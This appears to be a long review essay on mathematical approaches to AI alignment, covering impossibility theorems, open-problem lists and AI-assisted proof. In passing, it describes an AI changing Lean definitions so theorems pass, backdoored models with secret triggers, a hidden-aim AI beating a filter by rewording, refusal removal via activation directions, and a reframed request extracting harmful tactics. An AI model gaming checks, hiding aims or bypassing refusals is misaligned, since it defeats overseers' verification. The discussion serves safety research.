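Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, tries to extend the negative result to more realistic systems. Agarwal considers procedures that take an AI system and answer "aligned" or "unaligned", and defines three properties:

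- The procedure is *sound* if it never passes a misaligned system.
- It is *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one.
- It is *tractable* if its running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal concludes that no procedure can have all three properties when alignment means behaving well on an unlimited range of inputs. One argument for this is that checking whether a neural network's outputs meet simple conditions is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no procedure can always do it quickly and correctly unless P = NP. The other is that a tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system might behave perfectly on all of them.

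Agarwal illustrates both with a tiny system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those two values. A tester who tries no input in that range can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one.

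However, a procedure that can read θ can be sound, complete and very fast, because it only has to compare θ with 0.05. The argument about evidence therefore limits testing from outside but not procedures that read a system's parameters, although Agarwal states it for both. Agarwal also claims that removing either of the two barriers would leave the other intact. This is false for procedures that read parameters, because if P were equal to NP, they could check the simple conditions on neural networks quickly and correctly.

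Even without looking inside the system, a tester can nearly settle the example with one well-chosen question. If the system outputs 1 for the input 0.05, its threshold is below 0.05, so it is aligned. The only aligned system that fails this test is the one whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal proves that a sound tester with n questions must wrongly reject all aligned systems whose thresholds fall in some range at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, or at least 5% of all thresholds for nine questions. But in the proof, Agarwal sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the tester has chosen the questions. Real testers may not know exactly where that boundary lies, but this is the familiar problem of defining alignment, not a new limit on testing.

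The paper is more useful where it describes what developers can still do if they give up one property. If they give up tractability, they can use existing programs to check small networks exactly, though the time needed can grow exponentially. If they give up soundness, they can run ordinary tests, which are quick but may pass a dangerous system. If they give up completeness, they can prove good behaviour for a limited range of inputs.

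Agarwal tried the last option on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, whose output was supposed to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. It never certifies a false claim, but its bounds can be loose. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the method bounds x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. In Agarwal's test, the method certified areas covering up to 49% of the required region, but not the larger ones. For the whole region, it could prove only that the output was at least 0.0002. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may have broken the rule somewhere, in which case no sound method could have certified the whole region.

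This kind of result could change how a company words its safety claims. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content. Agarwal points out that this figure describes the model's behavior on the prompts OpenAI tested and doesn't limit what it does on others. A company that accepted the argument would state which inputs its evidence covers and which kind of error it might be making. The Alignment Research Center has responded to the difficulty of proof by looking for good estimates instead.

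### Advice that reaches both sides

Rice and Agarwal ask whether anyone can recognise a safe system. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, ask whether a system with every desirable property can exist. They start from an ordinary chatbot problem. When they asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, it refused. When they instead claimed to expect such treatment from a coworker and asked what to watch for, it listed the tactics, so someone who wants to hurt a coworker can get them by asking the second question.

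In their main model, a defender and an attacker play a game in which one side's loss is the other's gain, and an AI gives advice that both can read. Suppose a guard can watch either a vault or a storeroom, and a burglar tries one of them. The owner loses 3 if the burglar gets into the vault, 1 if he gets into the storeroom, and nothing if the guard is watching the room he tries. The guard does best by watching the vault 75% of the time, because the average loss is then 0.75 whichever room the burglar tries.

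Once the burglar knows the guard's strategy, he can work out his own. He should try the vault with the probability q that makes the guard's two choices equally good, so 3q = 1 − q and q is 25%. In a game with thousands of options, finding either side's best strategy from scratch is much harder, but once someone has published one side's strategy, the other side only has to solve linear equations.

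Mattsson and colleagues conclude that three conditions can't all hold:

1. The AI always gives the defender enough information to find her best strategy.
2. In at least one game, the AI's advice isn't enough for the attacker to find his.
3. The AI gives everyone the same advice, because it can't tell who is asking.

The proof assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can and can also solve linear equations. The result holds for almost all games of this type. A similar theorem holds for a game in which the attacker can solve any polynomial-time problem.

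"Harm" has an unusual meaning here. A guard who watches the vault 75% of the time loses 0.75 on average, however much the burglar knows. The advice therefore doesn't hurt a defender who follows it, but it can hurt one who never asked for it. The first condition is also very strong, because it requires the best possible help in every game. The theorem doesn't rule out an AI that gives defenders most of the help they need and attackers much less.

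Their second model suggests that such advice sometimes exists. The AI knows a fact that the players don't, and it can choose when to reveal it. In one game, the defender averages 0.5 if the AI always reveals the fact, the same as with no advice, and 0.75 if it reveals the fact only when that helps her. Claude did something similar when the researchers asked for an answer that would help only a sincere person. It recommended keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted manager, which is more useful to a victim than to a bully.

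An AI that tries to help can also make things worse. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who can't tell which makes only a minor attack, leaving the defender with a utility of 2. Now add an AI that truthfully announces the defender's strength whenever this helps the defender. A strong defender gets 3, because nobody attacks. But the attacker now treats silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average utility falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI would do better if it could commit in advance to saying nothing.

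Like Thornley's shutdown theorems, the main result lists conditions that cannot all hold, so designers must choose which to give up. The third is the most practical to drop, and designers can do so by checking who users are before giving them the most dangerous kinds of help. Companies already do this when they initially release some of their strongest models only to approved organisations. The theorem gives them a reason to continue rather than rely on finding a perfect way to word answers.

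### Why the answers haven't ended the dispute

Großmann combines results like these into a broader argument that researchers cannot solve alignment once and for all. The argument has three steps. First, people's values differ and change, partly under the influence of AI, so there is no fixed target. Second, even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. Third, systems that are aligned one by one could still cause harm together. For example, an AI might explain the structure of unfamiliar software to a small group of hackers and interpret its logs for them, giving answers that are each acceptable but together make an attack possible.

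The second step relies partly on theorems about the worst case, including Agarwal's. Großmann concedes that these don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify, but replies that a general guarantee has to cover the worst case. That is correct, but a developer needs a guarantee for one system, which may have been designed to make the proof easier. The third step is probably the strongest, and no proof about a single system could answer it unless the world model included all the other systems. Großmann therefore recommends investing now in monitoring, clear responsibility and more resilient institutions. ARIA has also moved towards resilience, though for different reasons.

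Dalrymple and Großmann could accept all of these theorems and still disagree. By Rice's theorem, no single method works for every system, but Dalrymple and colleagues only want a proof for each system that people decide to deploy. Their proofs would establish that a system is safe if the world model is accurate and the specification captures what people want. Großmann doubts that anyone can meet those conditions in an open and changing world. The remaining dispute is about how accurate world models can become, and whether systems simple enough to verify can be capable enough to compete with those that are too complex to verify. Nobody has stated either question precisely enough to prove an answer.

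Experiments could provide some evidence, at least for software. About a decade ago, the US defence research agency DARPA had teams attack vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, that ran formally verified software, and the verified parts withstood the attacks. ARIA is now funding some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. If an attack succeeds against a component whose proof is correct, the attackers must have found something the specification or the model left out.

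## Why researchers have not agreed on shared targets

Researchers can accept the same theorems and still disagree about which to try to prove next. Several people and organisations have published lists of open problems in alignment, and the lists barely overlap. Most number theorists, by contrast, would name the same few famous open problems.

### Three lists and a syllabus

Critch's 2016 list, *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1*, contains two open problems. The first, described earlier, is how to manage uncertainty well on fixed hardware. The second is how a program should work out which quantities it controls. In Critch's example, an agent chooses between two options. A second program searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that the agent will choose option 1. If it finds one, it puts 1,000,000 points in a box, and otherwise it leaves the box empty. Option 1 gives the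 agent whatever is in the box, and option 2 gives the same plus 1,000 points.

An agent that treats the box as fixed chooses option 2 and gets only 1,000 points. An agent that thinks it also controls the result of the search chooses option 1 and, if k is large enough, gets 1,000,000. The game is exactly specified, but nobody has a general rule for when a program should count such a search, or a slightly altered copy of itself, as under its control.

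The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, published a list of nine problem areas for complexity theorists. Four are about supervising stronger systems, mostly through debate. Another is about tasks with many acceptable answers, such as giving research advice, where an AI with a hidden aim could always choose the acceptable answer that serves that aim. One defence is to limit the AI's choice by accepting only answers whose text gives a certain value when run through a scrambling function. But if one wording in a thousand passes, the AI can get its preferred answer accepted by trying about a thousand rewordings.

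The fund also asks whether there is a "natural" class of functions that nobody can efficiently learn from examples but in which a defender can efficiently detect hidden triggers. "Natural" is undefined, so two researchers could disagree about whether an example answers the question.

Levine's September 2026 invitation to mathematicians lists eight problems. Three came up earlier: how much Löb's theorem can lengthen a proof, how many experiments reveal an agent's beliefs, and which goal a small network learns. The other five are about what happens inside networks, such as whether researchers can recover the concepts a network stores.

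The comparison also includes the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course in Toronto with ten weeks of topics. A syllabus shows what a teacher thinks newcomers need to know, though it isn't a list of open problems. The table groups all four roughly by subject, counting each week of the course as one item.

| Subject | Critch | UK fund | Levine | Toronto course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
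| Programs that reason about each other | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reasoning on fixed hardware | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervising stronger systems | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| What a network represents | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| What training produces | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Agents' goals and beliefs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacks, hidden failures and guarantees | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No subject appears in all four columns, and no problem is on more than one of the three lists. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the fund wrote its list for complexity theorists. A companion list on learning theory, from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes guarantees for agents on real hardware, which is close to one of Critch's problems.

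Researchers can also disagree about a problem they all consider important. The Alignment Project asks researchers to prove the computational no-coincidence conjecture. The Alignment Research Center, which proposed the conjecture, expects that it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true.

There has been at least one attempt to pool problems. Kumar (2025), in *contributing to an open problems list*, invited formal verification researchers to add theirs to a collection for a conference on alignment theory. The collection already had questions from the Alignment Research Center and from a group that studies causal incentives. Such a collection makes problems easier to find, but it doesn't show which matter most.

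### Problems written by AI

Levine's eight problems belong to a larger public collection called MAIS (Math for AI Safety). GPT-5.6 Sol audited the problems in Claude Fable's 200 or so pages, and those that passed became the collection's first entries. Anyone can now submit solutions, corrections or new problems.

An AI system can check whether a problem is open by searching the literature, and whether it is exact by trying to write it in Lean. There is no comparable way to check relevance. Some problems also passed the audit without being fully exact. For example, MAIS-02, which is about recovering an agent's beliefs, still seems to need a condition about causal links that are too weak to detect.

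In MAIS-07, Levine deliberately leaves a definition to the solver. The problem concerns the *learning coefficient* λ, which measures how plentiful good settings of a network's weights are. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best possible shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. For a network with a single weight w and loss w², these settings form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is ½. But training can stall at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but can still fall in some directions. The corresponding volume then doesn't shrink to zero, so the definition fails. Levine suggests a replacement but asks the solver to find the right one before proving anything about it.

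Mario Brčić maintains a related project, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which collects Lean proofs of results relevant to AI safety and records verdicts on submitted solutions to MAIS problems. Levine gives no count of problems solved. The clearest result so far is the gap Sol found in Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. Critch corrected the theorem, but nobody seems to have changed their mind about the safety of any AI system because of it.

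Elsewhere in mathematics, people can measure progress by counting solved problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) identified 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, of which 103 were still open and 93 partly solved. This count is informative because mathematicians cared about many of the problems long before AI could solve them. A similar count for alignment would be much less informative, because an AI system can add a hundred new problems overnight.

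### Beliefs about what could go wrong

Researchers' lists may differ because they fear different things. Levine is especially alarmed by gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without any single system turning against them. Companies hand decisions to AI systems they don't understand, because competitors that do so get ahead. Large institutions have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they consist of people. If they come to consist mostly of AI agents, their goals may drift.

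The Alignment Project's list focuses more on AI systems that give their supervisors plausible but wrong answers. A perfect debate protocol would expose those answers, but it wouldn't stop a company from replacing its staff.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Levine's list doesn't closely match Levine's own fears. Six of the eight problems are about what networks learn, which is relevant to the worry about systems nobody understands. Only one is about how agents interact, and none is about institutions. Levine organised the invitation by mathematical field, so that an algebraist could turn straight to the algebra problems.

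### How demanding a theorem should be

Researchers also disagree about how much computing power a theory may assume. Yudkowsky has argued that we couldn't state a solution to alignment even if we had unlimited computing power. With that much power, a short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible game. We therefore know what perfect play is and lack only a fast way to find it. Nobody can write the equivalent program for alignment, because it would need a definition of what to aim for. If Yudkowsky is right, work on idealised agents should come first.

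*About This Course*, from a 2024 university course on alignment, makes a milder case for idealised models. These models will differ from future AI systems in crucial ways, but researchers can vary their assumptions to see whether the conclusions are likely to change.

Critics of this approach can point out that limited computing power sometimes changes the problem itself. An honest player with unlimited power can always win the original debate game, but one with limited power can lose to an argument whose flaw nobody can find. People who studied only the idealised game would have missed this. But a more efficient debate protocol wouldn't answer Yudkowsky, because the theorems about debate define truth as the human judge's answers. These two kinds of research have different targets, and progress on one may contribute little to the other.

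Researchers also disagree about whether a guarantee must hold for every input or only on average. A model triggered by a secret signal, like the one triggered by the factors of RSA-2048, easily meets an average-case standard because ordinary prompts almost never contain the signal. People who worry about such models, or about attackers who could plant the signal and then use it, therefore want worst-case guarantees. But these are often unattainable. For example, the no-coincidence conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if its verifier had to be right about every circuit.

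The Alignment Project suggests requiring honesty rather than correctness, which might be an easier standard to meet. It tentatively defines an AI as honest if no small program with access to the AI can do noticeably better than chance at telling the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones. An AI that lied only about money would fail this test, because a program could look for questions about money. But an AI that honestly makes more mistakes on long sums than on short ones also seems to fail, because a program could sort its answers by length. The definition probably needs another condition, and finding it would be a worthwhile problem in itself.

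### How to tell whether a definition is right

Cryptographers adopted a shared definition of secure encryption partly because the old one had visibly failed. Alignment theorists rarely get such clear evidence. Levine sets out two definitions of an agent, for example, each with a long tradition behind it. In economics, an agent has a utility function and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. In one school of neuroscience, an agent has a *goal distribution* g, which gives a probability to each observation according to how much the agent would like to receive it. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected value of

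−log g(x) − I,

where x is its next observation and I is the information it expects x to provide about the hidden state of the world. The formula adds these values up over time.

Minimising the term −log g(x) is the same as maximising the utility log g(x), which is familiar in economics. The information term makes the neuroscientist's agent behave differently from the economist's. Suppose an agent can look inside a box whose contents don't affect anything it wants. The economist's agent has no reason to look, but the neuroscientist's agent does. If the contents are as uncertain as a coin toss, it will look even if the resulting observation is little more than half as probable under g as the one it would otherwise get.

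A theorem that holds for one kind of agent may not hold for another, and researchers have not agreed on a test for which kind better describes a language model.

Critch argues for theory on the grounds that the less developers depend on testing, the fewer chances there are for something to go wrong with a superintelligent system before they know it is safe. So theory is most valuable where testing would be dangerous. The same danger makes feedback hard to get, because these are the cases where it would be most harmful to discover through testing that a definition was wrong.

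Some problems avoid this difficulty. In MAIS-05, a small network learns the multiplication table of a finite group, a simple algebraic structure, and Levine asks how likely it is to learn each of several possible algorithms. Researchers have already published tables of what such networks learn, so they could quickly tell if a proposed theory was wrong. But learning a multiplication table is very different from anything people fear AI will do.

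Wei Dai, who has written about alignment for many years, thinks part of the problem is philosophical. Nobody knows, for example, how to weigh what people want now against what they would want after much more thought. If alignment depends on the answer, mathematicians can't agree on a target until philosophers make progress on it.

Levine sets such questions aside by aiming for AI that is *legible*, *steerable* and *cooperative*, three deliberately dry terms. Levine thinks people could define and measure all three with great mathematical effort, but reports that many safety researchers feel something essential is missing. Their concern is understandable, since a system that is easy to steer could serve a cruel user as well as a kind one.

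### Learning from trained models

Other researchers think they learn more from experiments on trained models than from any of this. Levine describes one in which Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. They could make the model refuse by adding that direction, or stop it refusing by subtracting it, and this worked in several publicly released models. Nobody had deduced this result from a definition of refusal. Critics also complain that much alignment theory would look the same if language models had never existed. Some theorists reply that this is deliberate, because they don't expect the most dangerous systems to resemble today's.

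The complaint is fair for some of the theory, but experiments also raise questions that researchers can probably answer only with mathematics. Networks appear to store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving concepts directions that are only roughly perpendicular. In Levine's example, five concepts share a plane, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. When two neighbouring concepts are both active at strength 1, each measures 1.31 instead of 1. Such errors are tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once.

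To find these directions, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes the first network's activations using as few directions as it can. Training penalises the autoencoder for the total strength of the directions it uses. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and always appear together, each at strength 1. Describing them separately takes a total strength of 2, while a single diagonal direction takes only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours merging them, and researchers who trust the autoencoder will think that the network stores one concept when it stores two.

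In practice, concepts tend to appear together, but not always. The problem in MAIS-03 is to determine when this method recovers the true directions and when it merges them. With an answer, researchers would know how far to trust a tool they already use, so this may be the most decisive of the eight problems. The answer would still depend on the bridge assumption that networks store concepts as directions in this way.

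### Problems people can solve

Researchers also have an incentive to choose problems they can solve. Critch invited readers to see whether they found the two problems on the 2016 list "intrinsically interesting" instead of arguing that the problems were relevant. Critch expected this interest to matter most in whether people worked on them. Levine advises newcomers to choose a problem in mathematical language they already know and to start with the simplest interesting case. Students on the Fields Institute course have one term to develop a research project that includes something new.

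This is good advice for an individual, who might otherwise spend ten years on a hopeless problem. But if everyone follows it, the field's targets will depend heavily on what mathematicians already know how to do. The Alignment Research Center spent about a person-year on its conjecture about cumulative squared error, partly because the conjecture was so precise, and later called that a strategic mistake.

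A problem can still be more important than it looks. Goldwasser and Micali arrived at their definition of secrecy by thinking about how to play poker over the telephone. They used this small problem to expose a fault in the definition everyone relied on. A solution to a small alignment problem is more likely to matter if it does something similar, such as showing that a widely used method can fail.

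### The case for many targets

The lack of agreement may be good for the field. The Alignment Project says it is very uncertain whether existing approaches will succeed, and it invites proposals for entirely new ones. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency instead committed public money to the world models and proofs that Dalrymple argued for in *Mathematics for Safe AI*. If ten approaches each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If everyone had worked on the original debate game after 2018, obfuscated arguments would have set back the whole field.

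But the approaches aren't independent. Suppose they all rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, such as that people can judge simple questions reliably. If each approach has a 20% chance of success when the assumption is true and no chance when it is false, each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 45%. A list of the assumptions the approaches share would help funders diversify better than a list of problems does.

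The argument for trying different approaches justifies only part of the disagreement. Cryptographers share a definition of secure encryption and still compete to build different methods that meet it. The definition makes their competition more useful, because everyone can tell when somebody has broken a method. Alignment researchers disagree about what a method has to achieve as well as how to achieve it, so they may not be able to tell which methods have failed.

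### Whether people should write definitions and leave proofs to AI

In 2026, AI systems could prove so much that researchers had to reconsider what people should do. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a post written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, had already proposed that alignment theorists agree on formal definitions and prepare 100 to 1,000 questions each, so that they would know what to ask once AI systems could write difficult proofs. When a reader asked what the question bank looked like, the post's author, then an undergraduate, replied that it didn't exist because the language for asking the questions didn't exist. Most of the necessary objects hadn't yet been defined in Lean, including Nash equilibria, a basic concept in game theory.

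Some mathematicians now work roughly as the post suggested. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents from two companies found the proofs, wrote the Lean code, drafted the text and reviewed one another's work. The human author chose the questions, selected results, edited the main text and checked the main formal definitions. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi remarks that often the only barrier to a result is that nobody has asked a model the right question. After OpenAI's model solved the ten problems, people got other models to solve at least one of them.

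People have good reasons to keep control of the statements. Manifund's *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, a project proposal on a funding site, reports that Claude Code occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Lean can't detect this, because the new theorem may be correct. The proposal favours having people write the statements, which works best when the statements are much shorter than the proofs.

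AI systems also misread problems. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI agent that was given open problems from mathematicians at ETH Zurich. Based on two cases, the paper identifies misinterpretation as a significant way for the agent to fail. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that OpenAI returned proposed solutions to 21 of the researchers' open problems. The researchers consider 10 of these genuine solutions to the problems they had set.

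People also make mistakes when they write formal statements. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) includes 90 open problems with formal statements. Its compilers warn that if a proof checker accepts a solution to one of them, the reason is more likely to be an error in the statement than new mathematics, so they review every such case before claiming that a problem is solved.

In all of these errors, a formal statement doesn't match a problem that experts already understand. Judging whether an alignment problem is worth stating is even harder, because researchers disagree about what matters and so have no accepted answer to check an AI system's choice against. This is a reason to doubt the part of Sol's audit about relevance to safety, even though Sol checked proofs well enough to find an error in a published theorem.

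Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that people must now take responsibility for deciding which questions matter. AI can help them explore the possibilities, but Braverman holds that a machine "cannot decide what matters to *us*". The argument works well for pure mathematics, where a theorem can be important simply because people value it. It applies less well to alignment, because whether developers can learn anything about a real system from a theorem doesn't depend on what mathematicians value. An AI system could in principle become better than people at judging whether a theorem is useful in this way.

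Braverman also gives a reason not to leave all the proofs to machines. Mathematicians acquired their judgement through years of doing mathematics, and Braverman thinks they need it for the work ahead. If alignment theorists stop proving things, they may get worse at choosing definitions. Stanford's course *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* emphasises formalising ideas, the skill that would matter most if machines wrote the proofs, but nobody knows how well people can learn it without also proving theorems.

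Defining and proving may be hard to separate in any case, because people often discover that a definition is wrong by trying to prove something with it. Chen, Li and Xun found that the first version of the main theorem on prover-estimator debate was wrong, and the correction required a new definition of stability. An AI system can find such faults too, as Sol did with Critch's theorem. But there are usually several ways to repair a definition, each giving a different theorem, and someone who knows what the theorem is for has to choose among them.
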